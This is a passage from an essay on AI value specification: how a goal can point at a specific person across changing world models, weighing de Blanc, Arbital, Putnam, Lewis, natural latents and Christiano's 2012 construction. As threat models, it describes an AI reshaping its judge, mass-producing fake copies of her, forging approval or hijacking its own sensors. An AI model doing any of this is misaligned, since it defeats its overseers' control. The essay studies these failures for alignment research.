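The designer still has to choose when the stage occurs. If it comes after the AI has started talking to Alice, the AI can influence the version of Alice that will judge it. A stage from before the AI existed avoids this problem, because the AI cannot change what Alice was like then. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* relies on a past user so heavily that it leaves even the choice of a decision theory to that user's deliberation. But an earlier Alice knows less and may hold views she would later outgrow. The definition can give her facts to read, though reading about raising a child or losing a friend may not change her as the experience would.

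A compromise would be to consult Alice at many dates and give more weight to the dates when she most resembles the woman who finished the design. Parfit's work suggests measuring this resemblance by connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. He distinguishes it from continuity, which is an overlapping chain of such links. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over a lifetime. Parfit argues that it cannot be irrational to care less about a future self with whom one is less connected.

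Continuity alone would be a poor test for a pointer. An AI could change Alice's values slightly every day, keep each day's Alice strongly connected to the previous day's, and end up with a judge the original Alice would have detested. Weighting by connectedness would reduce that judge's influence, but it would also reduce the influence of an Alice who had changed her mind for good reasons.

A date may not pick out a single stage if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the world, and each branch has a weight that is used as a probability. Alice would then be dividing constantly, without any surgery. Splits after the chosen stage don't matter if the definition uses only that stage, but earlier splits leave Alices at the same date who have lived different lives. Anchoring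 the pointer to the AI's own inputs excludes branches where those inputs differ, but not branches where the inputs are the same and Alice differs.

Across branches, some Alice probably approves of almost anything and another disapproves of it, so requiring approval from at least one Alice would be useless, and so would requiring it from all of them. Counting the Alices is also difficult. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* finds that many-worlds conflicts with the view that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter.

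A pointer can use branch weights instead of a count. If branches with 90% of the weight contain an Alice who rates X at 9, and the rest contain one who rates it at 4, the average is 8.5. An AI that believed in only one world, and was 90% sure that its Alice would rate X at 9 rather than 4, would calculate the same expected utility. So an AI that averages this way doesn't have to know whether the other branches exist.

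### Earliest instance, all instances or a weighted average

Even without quantum branches, a very large world could contain many instances of Alice, meaning things whose state matches the one the pointer specifies. If they are all exact copies and the definition prescribes their inputs, they give the same ratings, so any sensible rule for choosing among them or combining their ratings gives the same U(w). The rule matters when some matches are fakes, or when the definition uses what the instances actually say.

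Choosing the earliest instance excludes copies that people make later from recordings of Alice. But if an older civilization simulated many possible planets and happened to run an exact copy of her before she was born, it would select that copy, whose surroundings the civilization controlled. In relativity, the order of two events too far apart for light to travel between them also depends on the observer's motion, so there may be no fact about which of two distant instances came first. Choosing the instance closest in time to some known event would exclude the ancient simulation, but it would require a reliable way to identify the event.

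A designer could instead require the approval of all instances by scoring each world by its lowest rating, which gives every instance a veto. If one controlled copy believes that every available world contains hidden torture, she will rate them all 0, and the AI will have no reason to prefer any of them.

Averaging removes the veto but gives the most influence to whoever makes the most copies. *QACI*, a post about how the QACI proposal could locate its user's data, distinguishes naive errors, which produce garbled results, from adversarial ones, in which some agent creates false matches to manipulate the AI. The agent might be distant aliens, or the AI itself, trying to make its job easier by filling most of the region it can affect with fakes. Suppose the real Alice rates X at 9 and Y at 4, while 999,999 copies under someone else's control rate them at 1 and 10. With equal weights, the averages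 are almost exactly 1 and 10, so Alice has practically no influence.

The AI could instead weight each instance by the simplicity of its address, as a simplicity prior weights hypotheses. Mass-producing copies then achieves much less. Specifying one copy among a million takes about 20 extra bits, so the million copies together weigh about as much as a single instance at the address of the whole group. But an adversary could put one fake somewhere unusually easy to specify. If Alice's address takes 300 bits and the fake's takes 280, the fake gets about a million times her weight.

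## Finding a person in a world model that has no concept of people

Any rule for choosing among instances of Alice assumes that the AI can find an instance of her in its model. An ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. An AI that learns its own model may end up with an ontology its designers have never seen, and may replace that ontology when it learns something new. A pointer written for one ontology can refer to nothing in another.

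### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when its new model of the world lacks the things its goal was defined in terms of. In de Blanc's example, an agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms, leaving its utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, even though these stay the same when the model changes, because designers care about the world outside the agent, and such an agent might manipulate its inputs.

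He proposes a translation instead. Programmers write a first ontology O₀ by hand and define a utility function U on its states. The agent later comes to believe a different model, O₁. If a function φ maps each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, the agent can score a new state s as U(φ(s)). If φ gives several old states with different probabilities, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

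To find φ, de Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, a model takes in the agent's action, moves to its next state and produces an observation. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, so their states can be compared however they are labelled. He looks for φ and a second function, translating from O₀ back to O₁, that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. Corresponding states should also produce similar observations. A program adjusts both functions to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

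In his worked example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end has a utility of 1 and standing anywhere else has a utility of 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs produced this translation:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility |
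|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as its programmers would hope. This is partly because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been the second square of the four, which looks just like the third, the same translation would give the second square of the five a utility of 1 and the third a utility of about 0.5. The translation is also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. A step right from the new square 3 always leads to square 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and square 5 a probability of about 0.5.

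Suppose the hand-written model has an entry for Alice that records whether she approves of the AI's actions, and the new model describes cells. Then φ would turn each arrangement of cells into a probability that Alice approves. But the AI would still calculate utility in the old model's terms, so anything that model left out would not affect the result. U(w) depends on what Alice would conclude after long reflection, which depends on details of her brain that a yes-or-no entry doesn't contain. If the AI's observations are the same whether Alice or her twin is answering, the translation may also treat the two women like the corridor's middle squares.

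De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. The method also requires a first model that the programmers understand, and an AI that learns its model entirely from data may never have such a model.

### Looking for diamond in AIXI's hypotheses

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. The goal is deliberately simple. Diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the designers don't have to convey complicated values. But they may not know what the universe is ultimately made of or, even if they do, how the program's model represents it.

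The first candidate is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It extends Solomonoff's method to programs that turn the agent's actions into its observations and rewards, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. To make it maximize diamond instead, its designers would need to calculate the amount of diamond each program represents. They understand a program's output, because it has to match the bits from AIXI's webcam, but they don't know the format of the rest. The best program may contain a simulation of every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for calculating the amount of diamond from an arbitrary program's working memory.

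The designers could reward AIXI for receiving pictures of diamonds, but then it would arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it pictures.

Like the diamonds, Alice is an unlabelled part of a much larger program. If the designers ask for video of her nodding, a forged video will satisfy the request.

The program may not simulate Alice directly. An example on Arbital is a program that simulates a different universe, where a superintelligent civilization predicts what AIXI will see next. To find Alice there, a pointer would have to decode that universe, locate the civilization, decode its thinking, and then find its idea of her.

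### An agent that believes only in atoms

The obvious response is to require every hypothesis to use a format the designers know. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a universe of classical atoms, as a physicist in 1900 might have described it. A carbon atom is an object of type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A fixed bridge rule links the modelled world to the agent's observations by converting simulated light falling on the webcam into bits. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6, and this count has a definite value in every hypothesis.

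The agent runs into difficulty when it sees the results of quantum experiments. It cannot believe in a quantum universe, because none of its hypotheses describes one. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer built out of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then takes everything it has seen, including every diamond ring, to be part of the simulation, where there are no objects of type 6. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, in the universe that it thinks contains the computer, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do.

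An agent that accepted quantum physics but cared only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms would behave in the same way. Suppose it gives classical universes a total probability of p, and gives every quantum universe the same utility c. The expected utility of an action a is then:

p × (expected diamond if a is taken in a classical universe) + (1 − p) × c

The second term is the same for every action, so it never affects which action is best. Even if p is one in a billion, the agent chooses its actions based only on their effects in the classical universes.

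The equivalent mistake with Alice is to make people the basic objects of every hypothesis. Suppose each person has a name, a location and a set of opinions, and U(w) depends on the opinions of the person named Alice. This might work well until the AI learns that a small brain injury can change someone's opinions, which is hard to explain if people have no parts. The simplest hypothesis still available might be that a huge number of clerks, each of them a basic person, calculate the behaviour of cells by hand and send the results to the webcam. The real Alice, at the keyboard, would then be a pattern in the clerks' paperwork, so the AI would be indifferent to her conclusions and would try to please whichever clerk was named Alice.

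Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and keep making diamond. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody had a candidate formula for it. A formula would also have to settle cases that the old definition never raised. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent would have to decide whether it counted. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide how many of them a chimpanzee would need to count as a person. If a designer redefines Alice as a pattern of neural connections, the new definition determines whether it still refers to her after a stroke, and whether it also refers to a simulated copy.

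This can happen without any new physics. A realistic AI would describe the world at several levels, using wings to think about aircraft and atoms to think about chemistry, and might find a more efficient way to represent something at any time. For example, it might merge Alice and her twin into one type of customer because they buy the same things. That error is quite unlike the hall of clerks. The difference supports the view in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) that "ontology identification" covers many problems needing different methods. Some involve changes in the level of detail, and others involve changes of context.

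### Why asking the programmers doesn't escape the problem

An AI that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but then its goal has to define "programmer". Arbital points out that the same problem can recur with this definition. If the goal defines programmers as being made of carbon atoms and the AI's new model contains only quantum fields, the AI can't find anyone to ask.

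An AI that asks its programmers which objects in its model are diamonds must first find the programmers in that model, so asking replaces one search with another. Asking may not do even that when the AI is looking for Alice, because she is probably one of the programmers, and the AI would have to find her before it could ask her which object is Alice.

The designers could instead count any text that arrives through a specified channel as the programmer's answer. This requires no concept of a person, but it gives the AI no reason to object if someone else is typing, and some reason to type the answer itself. If the designers define the programmer more broadly, so that the AI would recognize her through a different webcam, the AI again has to find her in its model.

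Programmers may be able to avoid the problem in practice for a while. If the AI's representation changes slowly enough for them to read the updates, they can reattach the pointer by hand after each change. This works only as long as they understand the model and the AI continues to allow the repairs.

A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, since nobody expects a real designer to tie a word to a particular object in a hand-coded ontology. The commenter argues that an AI would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and would revise its beliefs about what the word refers to as its beliefs about physics changed. This seems right, since biologists didn't conclude that their friends were unreal when they discovered cells. But an AI can know whom people mean by "Alice" while its objective uses something else, and the commenter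 accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. Whether designers can build a pointer out of a concept the AI has learned is a separate question.

### Finding Alice in a rock

If nobody knows the model's format, a designer might let the pointer search for any decoding that reveals Alice. Two arguments by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggest that such a search would succeed almost everywhere, whether or not she was there.

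In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument. In this reconstruction, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. It therefore passes through seven different sets of physical states, s₁ to s₇, in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. If we label s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between states A and B does.

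The labels could also stand for seven successive states of Alice's mind. A running program's memory also passes through a long series of different states, unless the program gets stuck in a loop. The same method would therefore read Alice's thoughts into a hypothesis in which she was never born. With a different choice of labels, the series would end with her approving of anything the AI liked.

Chalmers replies that the labels match only what actually happened. To implement the machine, the rock would also have to go from A to B if it had been warmer that day, or if it had reached A in some other way. It would also need counterparts for the states that the machine could have entered but didn't. *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* likewise objects that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak. The objection matters for U(w) because U(w) depends on what Alice would conclude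 from information she may never receive, and labels for seven minutes of her actual thinking don't determine that.

However, Chalmers then shows that a system with a clock and a dial can meet the stronger requirement. A clock is any part that runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays wherever it is set. Suppose the dial is at 1 during the actual run. We label the successive clock states with the dial at 1 as the states that the machine goes through. If the machine has a state that never came up, we assign it to the first clock state with the dial at 2, and assign the states that would follow it to the next clock states. Repeating this with other dial settings gives every transition a reliable physical counterpart. The result covers machines that take no input, so it doesn't apply directly to Alice, but it shows that reliable transitions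 alone are not enough.

His own solution is to require more structure inside each state (summarized in Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). The machine's state has several components, which must correspond to parts of the physical system that affect one another in the same pattern. A decoding of Alice would then need separate parts for, say, her mood and her memory of this morning, and a change in one would have to affect the other as it does in her.

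Putnam's other argument is about language, and Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives a version of it. The theory that Alice typed the file and her twin did not can be made true of three pebbles if "Alice" refers to the first, "her twin" to the second, "the file" to the third, and "typed" to a relation that holds only between the first and the third. Any consistent theory, however long, can be made true in this way of any world that contains enough things. So if "Alice" refers to whatever makes the designers' description of her true, it could refer to almost anything. Adding that typing must be a causal process doesn't help, because "causal" can be reinterpreted too.

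### Lewis's reply and its limits

Lewis answers that a constraint on reference differs from another sentence in the theory, because the interpretation must satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about it true. For example, designers who write "use a short decoder" in a text for the AI to interpret have only added a sentence. A program that counts the bits in each decoder and rejects the long ones enforces the limit whatever anybody means by "short".

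He favours the constraint that some things are better candidates for reference than others, because their boundaries follow real divisions in nature. He can refer to an object that consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but it is a poor candidate. The best candidates are the fundamental properties that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are worse candidates, since defining them from physics takes long chains of definitions, but an utterly miscellaneous collection would take far longer ones. The correct interpretation is the one that best combines good candidates with making what people say true.

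A simplicity prior over decoders is a mechanical version of this. The rock contains no information specific to Alice, so a decoder that reads her thoughts out of it has to contain those thoughts itself, which makes it very long. If a hypothesis simulates her, the decoder only has to find her and read off her state. A strong preference for short decoders therefore excludes the rock and the pebbles.

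Naturalness is much less useful for choosing among candidates that are all fairly natural. Lewis expects some indeterminacy to remain. In Quine's well-known example, "rabbit" might refer to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits or to parts still attached to rabbits, and Lewis thinks the alternatives are at most slightly worse candidates. Alice, Alice this afternoon and Alice's brain are similarly close, but they can lead to different values of U(w).

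It is also unclear whether naturalness is objective. Lewis relies on divisions that exist in nature, whereas description length depends on the choice of universal machine. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural physical states would be enough. The philosopher Matej Drobňák argues that Lewis's test works properly only when all the candidates are defined in the same fundamental terms. An AI's hypotheses may not meet this condition. Alice is a basic object in the model made of people, but defining her in a quantum model takes an extremely long chain of definitions. A length limit generous enough to find her in the quantum model may also admit decoders that pick out many other things in the model made of people.

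Philosophers still disagree about the theory. *Lewis on magnetism* argues that the theory was never Lewis's considered view. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* discusses whether the meanings of logical words also need ranking. A designer can largely ignore the second dispute, because a computer carries out logical operations without interpreting the words for them.

### Restricting hypotheses to causal models

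Arbital suggests restricting hypotheses to a form that designers can search but that is still general enough to describe almost any world. One example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a causal model whose variables repeat at each step in time. Unlike an arbitrary program, such a network has a part that corresponds to "the cause of this picture". A pointer could then search for the cause of pictures of diamonds, or of Alice, and repeat the search whenever the model changed.

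Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) works through an example small enough to check. The world has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step, r takes the old value of s, v takes the old value of r, and s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true. One time in a hundred, s gets the opposite value. The agent can see s and v, and its goal is to make its action match "the environment variable that is not observed".

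Nobody tells the agent that r exists. But its observations mostly repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four possible combinations, so the agent needs at least one more variable to explain what it sees. The simplest network that fits has exactly one more. The description in the goal matches that variable, so the agent pursues a goal about something it has never observed. Hibbard also shows that the agent will not interfere with its own sensors, because this would make its estimates of r worse.

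Picking out the right thing depends on the agent's preference for simpler rules. The agent could have predicted the same observations by replacing r with a hidden variable that is true when exactly one of r and s is true, but then the goal would have picked out the wrong thing. The agent prefers r because the rules for the other variable are longer.

Hibbard wants to extend this to real people, with goals such as keeping John Smith healthy. The designers would identify Smith by his name, address and description, and by images and other recordings. Hibbard assumes there is an algorithm that can match this information to something in the learned model, but acknowledges that it may find no match. Several variables might also match, because a model of the real world would have an enormous number of unobserved variables, while his small world had only one.

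Arbital adds that a causal network can imitate a computer. The simplest network that fits the data might consist of the memory cells of a machine running a program that simulates the world. The cause of Alice's picture would then be a memory cell. AIXI-atomic fails in the same way, because when the permitted hypotheses don't fit the world, the best of them may simulate a hypothesis the designers ruled out.

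More recent research has mostly studied neural networks, where the question is whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The theory that Geiger and colleagues use is called causal abstraction. It compares a detailed system L with a simpler model H by means of a translation τ from states of L to states of H. Someone makes a change i inside L, lets L run and translates the result. Someone else translates the change first, to i′, and runs H with it. H is an abstraction of L if the results always agree:

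τ(result of L with i) = result of H with i′

In one of their examples, H is a circuit that checks whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal, whether another two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. In the neural network that implements it, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The two neurons have the same value only when the inputs are equal, so the circuit's first answer corresponds to a relation between the two neurons rather than either neuron alone.

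By this standard, a model contains Alice if some translation of its variables responds to changes as her brain would. This is the kind of requirement Chalmers wanted, because it covers what would have happened as well as what did. But whether a model meets it depends on which translations are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if translations are unrestricted, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

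They also tested this on language models with random, untrained parameters. The algorithm completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models had learned nothing, but with a powerful enough translation they passed every test for implementing the algorithm. Putnam's rock has the same problem, since the translation was performing the computation.

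Allowing only linear translations avoids the result. But networks seem to encode some information in non-linear ways, which this restriction could miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against its accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) therefore defines abstraction relative to a chosen family of translations, which leaves researchers to justify their choice.

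One finding favours Lewis. As the language models were trained, simpler translations became enough for a perfect score, so a translation's complexity does seem to be evidence of whether the network really implements the algorithm. Nobody has established how simple a translation would have to be before a designer could trust it to find Alice.

### When two models must share a concept

Another approach is to ask which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study latent variables, which are unobserved variables that a model uses to explain observations. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to a uniform state. Either of two separate portions of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, a condition they call redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no further information about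 the other, a condition they call mediation. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Suppose the designers' concept is a natural latent, and the AI's model makes the same predictions as theirs about the two portions. Suppose also that the AI's own latent variables, whatever they are, account for everything the portions have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the AI's variables then determine the designers' concept. The temperature can be worked out from either portion, so it is part of what they have in common, and the AI's variables must include it.

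No other kind of concept comes with this guarantee. The AI might use either the first portion or the second as its latent variable, so a concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from that variable only if each portion alone determines it. If the conditions hold approximately, the conclusion also holds approximately.

This gives some reason to expect that a very different model would still contain something corresponding to Alice. Two recordings of her made years apart would both reveal her face, her voice and much of her character. But the theorem covers only what both recordings reveal, so it leaves out a private memory that affected neither, even though her judgment after long reflection might depend on that memory. And if filming her twin would have produced the same recordings, they don't determine which woman they show.

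Wentworth and Lorell also note that some sets of observations have no natural latent. When one exists, the theorem implies that some function of the AI's variables gives the designers' concept, but it does not show which function. The designers would still have to find that function, probably by starting from data they already have about Alice.

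## Defining a person by recordings of them

Designers who cannot find Alice in an AI's model could define her by data they already have. Christiano took this approach in his 2012 construction. His definition identifies the simplest program that accounts for a body of data about one person, then uses that program in place of the person. When he announced the construction, Christiano wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with the values it defines, but that they were at least precise enough for people to state their objections concretely.

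### A brain, a computer and a number

The construction uses H, a mathematical description of a particular human brain, and T, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. In this example, the human is Alice.

1. The designers collect a large amount of data about Alice. It might be detailed brain imaging, or a log of everything that goes into and comes out of a sealed box where she sits.
2. H is the simplest program that reproduces the data. If the technology to emulate a whole brain already existed, the designers could use an emulation as H and skip the search.
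3. T is a computer that exists only as mathematics. A Turing machine with an input tape would do, and so would a version of the programming language Python with no memory limit.
4. The definition connects the two. Whatever H types goes to T, and whatever T displays becomes H's next input.
5. After as much work as H wants to do, it submits a number. This number is U, and the AI's goal is to make it as large as possible.

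The AI only has to reason about what U is likely to be, so nobody has to run any of this. Bostrom calls the boxed person the "crypt". The other half of the idea is to work out someone's values by asking what they would do in a favourable environment, which Christiano calls "explicit" extrapolation.

The formula U(w) takes a world as its input and rates it. Christiano's U has no input, so how an AI could increase it depends on what the modelled Alice does with T. With unlimited computing power, she can simulate our world, including the AI, and watch what the AI does. Suppose she submits 0.9 if the AI cures malaria and 0.1 if it paves over Africa. The simulated AI runs the same program as the real one, so they make the same choice. When the real AI decides to cure malaria, it can infer that U is 0.9.

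This requires an AI that takes into account the logical consequences of its own program's decisions, wherever that program runs. Updateless decision theory is an attempt to describe such an agent. Christiano expected a properly formulated version to work, but he had doubts about the step in which the AI observes the world and draws mathematical conclusions from it.

One participant in the 2012 discussion described the arrangement as a trade between the AI, which can act in our world but cares only about a number inside a computation, and the modelled people, who can set that number and care a great deal about our world but cannot act in it. The same participant worried that the AI's expected behaviour might lead the modelled people to choose a definition that is easy to maximize. Another participant replied that the program should take no input from the AI and should avoid simulating it until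 the people inside know how to do so safely. Nothing in the mathematics enforces this, so it depends on Alice's caution.

T also has to handle mistakes. If Alice starts a program that never finishes, she may never submit a number. The definition could stop any program that takes more than a million years, for example, but Christiano wants her to eventually be able to run arbitrarily long computations, which any fixed limit would prevent. One suggestion was to give T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever finish. No real computer can do this for every program, but T doesn't have to be a real computer. The instruction would, however, make U harder for the AI to reason about.

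### Why the definition needs no concept of a person

In the diamond problem, the designers had to recognize carbon in a program's working memory without knowing the memory's format. Christiano's definition uses only the inputs and outputs of the program H, and the designers chose the format of both when they made the recordings. The definition would work the same way whether H represented Alice in terms of neurons, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. The AI could also replace its model of physics without affecting the definition, because H explains a fixed file rather than the AI's changing observations.

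This is the construction's main advantage, and it also handles some of the lookalikes. Alice's twin would not have typed the same million answers, so a program that models the twin fails to reproduce the file. A distant duplicate would have typed them, but if she is an exact copy, the same program models both women, so it doesn't matter which one the designers recorded.

The question of ontology returns when the data are brain scans. If the data are a log of questions and answers, H already has an input for a new question, but a program that reproduces a series of scans need not have any place to connect a computer screen. The designers would have to specify which part of the simulated activity is the input to Alice's eyes and which part moves her fingers. That means finding eyes and fingers inside an unknown program, which is the task they wanted to avoid.

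The other place is inside T, where the modelled Alice has to find our world before she can judge what the AI does to it. Christiano suggested that she could run simulations by brute force until she found worlds like Earth. She would then need her own way to decide which was ours, perhaps by searching for a woman whose recordings match the file. Her advantages over the designers include unlimited computing power and a human understanding of what she is looking for. But a participant objected that no moral person would run the search, because simulating every possible world would mean creating some full of suffering. Alice might regard those worlds as real even if the designers regard her as hypothetical.

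### Two programs that fit the same recording

To see how the search for H works, suppose the recording consists of Alice's replies to people who want to buy her old bicycle. She has refused £20 and £50, and accepted £100, £150 and £200. Programs A and B both reproduce all five replies. Program A accepts any offer of £80 or more. Program B does the same, except that it refuses anything over £1,000, because nobody honest would pay that much for an old bicycle.

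If A is 40 bits long and B is 52, a simplicity prior weights them in the ratio 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁵², or 4,096 to 1. With no other candidates, A has a probability of about 99.98%. But the real Alice is suspicious of large offers. If someone offers her £5,000 and she refuses, A no longer fits and B's probability rises to 100%.

Program C, at 60 bits, behaves like B except that it accepts any large offer from a relative. All the offers so far came from strangers, so they don't distinguish C from B.

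| Offer | Alice's reply | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 from a stranger | No | No | No | No |
| £150 from a stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| £5,000 from a stranger | No | Yes | No | No |
| £5,000 from her brother | Not recorded | Yes | No | Yes |

B is now ahead of C by 256 to 1, and only an offer from Alice's brother would distinguish them. In general, two programs that disagree about some question can both fit the recordings until somebody asks it, and until then the prior determines their relative weight. The prior favours B because B is eight bits shorter, but that difference depends on the programming language as much as on Alice, and a different universal machine could easily reverse it.

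Real people are also inconsistent. Alice might accept £90 on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday because she slept badly, and a program that had to match every reply exactly would waste bits storing such accidents. The usual remedy is to let programs give probabilities. The weight of a program p is then:

weight of p = 2^(−length of p) × the probability p gives to the recorded replies

A longer program can now overtake a shorter one gradually. Suppose program B assigns each of Alice's actual replies a probability of 0.95, while program A, which is 12 bits shorter, assigns each 0.90. Each reply shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 0.078 bits, so B catches up after 154 replies. But if their predictions differ only for offers over £1,000, and Alice never receives one, B never catches up.

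All three programs resemble a person deciding about a bicycle, but the search doesn't require this. Christiano warned in 2011 that the simplest program to fit the data may describe a whole universe. He also pointed out that someone who knows that others are modelling her may act to shape the model. If Alice expects her replies about bicycles to become part of an AI's goal, she has a reason to answer as the person she would like to be.

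### Why fragile minds might be easier to specify

Small changes to a brain can have large effects on the person, and Christiano has argued that this makes a brain easier rather than harder to specify from imperfect data. If a slightly wrong simulation of Alice soon makes bad predictions, observations of Alice soon rule it out. A mind less sensitive to such changes would be harder to specify, because many different programs would produce the same behaviour.

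The arithmetic supports him when the errors show up in behaviour. Suppose the correct program gives each of Alice's yes-or-no replies a probability of 0.95, while a damaged version just guesses, giving each a probability of 0.5. Each reply then multiplies the odds in favour of the correct program by 1.9, which is about 0.93 bits of evidence. Even if the damaged program were 1,000 bits shorter, the correct one would become more probable after about 1,080 replies, which Alice could type in an afternoon or two.

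Christiano also compares a brain to a computer, which would stop doing anything useful if bits in its memory flipped at random. That possibility hardly matters to someone predicting what the computer will do, unless they expect bits to flip. The simplicity prior also somewhat favors an undamaged Alice, because a program for Alice with random damage has to specify where the damage is, so it is usually longer than the program for Alice alone.

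But the search will also consider simplified versions of Alice, which are shorter because they leave things out, so its main choice will not be between Alice and damaged versions of her. Suppose Alice has a memory of a week she spent with her dying grandfather, and nothing she did during the recordings depended on it. A program that omits the memory predicts the recordings just as well and uses fewer bits. The prior therefore gives it more weight, unless some compact theory of the rest of her life also produces the memory without extra bits. The fragility argument doesn't rule this program out, because it makes no wrong predictions about the recordings.

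Even a lifetime of typing could leave out much of the information in Alice's brain. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Typing conveys perhaps 10 bits a second, allowing for the predictability of ordinary text. If Alice typed without a break for eighty years, she would produce about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or roughly one bit for every 4,000 synapses. Many synapses may make no difference to her judgment, and much of a brain's structure is common to all humans, so the amount of information needed could be far smaller. Brain imaging would provide more data per second, but it would raise the difficulty with eyes and fingers.

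Christiano also answers that the definition doesn't need every detail. He thinks designers should use a model of a mind only to define values indirectly, as in "do whatever it is that people want". Such an instruction can tolerate errors in the model. If the modelled Alice has forgotten her grandfather but still cares about getting the answer right, she can use T to reconstruct what she has lost, or to consult models of other people. This seems the strongest reply available, and it means the recordings only have to determine a person who would try to work out what Alice's values are, rather than the values themselves.

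### Centuries at a terminal that nobody has used

Whether that person exists depends on how H behaves in circumstances unlike any recording. The designers can record Alice for years, but they can't record her first hour with a computer that answers every mathematical question instantly, or her thousandth year of work. The bicycle data lacked an offer from her brother only by chance, and someone could have arranged one, but no one could collect the data missing here.

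More data of the ordinary kind might help if people's behaviour had a simple underlying explanation, since a program that captured it would extend to new cases. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in the year 3000 from a few centuries of observations because the same simple laws apply throughout. Similarly, if H simulates Alice's neurons accurately, it should respond to a strange environment as she would, but if it is a long list of her habits, it may do anything. The recordings alone don't show which kind of program H is, and the definition rules out inspecting H to find out.

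The participants in the 2012 discussion mostly worried about the real Alice in this position. One imagined kidnapping someone, putting him in a box and giving him the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question. This person might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person in his construction, unlike a prisoner in an empty room, would have unlimited computing power. One of her first projects would probably be to make herself an extremely pleasant environment. She could also create colleagues from copies of herself, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth.

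The critics saw dangers in this too. She might create an attractive companion, then another pleasure, and put off the work forever. Early decisions about her surroundings could affect later ones in unpredictable ways. Before she had any help, she would have to design a society of copies and keep both its values and her own from drifting. One critic thought this far too hard for one person. Another suggested testing such an environment, which would at least provide data from conditions slightly stranger than ordinary life.

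Christiano himself noted that a person who finds herself with an apparently infinite computer will soon realize she is in a hypothetical situation, and may change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. This could be serious if she is partly selfish. One participant pointed out that the modelled people might decide to look after themselves, and set U so that the AI valued them over the biological humans outside. An exact copy of Alice could rate outcomes just as Alice would and still pose this danger, because the construction lets the copy discover that she is not the woman in the recordings.

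*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists two advantages of this kind of proposal: the AI doesn't learn a fixed set of human values, and its conclusions stay open to new evidence and ideas. Yet H comes from data collected in one period. When asked what would happen once humans had changed themselves a great deal, Christiano answered that H is only where the process starts, and that the process could go on to simulate the sorts of minds that people become. This didn't satisfy the questioner, because the AI would reason about most of those simulations without anyone running them. The earlier question of whether the recordings support the AI's conclusions applies here too, with more steps of inference between them.

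### What language models can do with an interview

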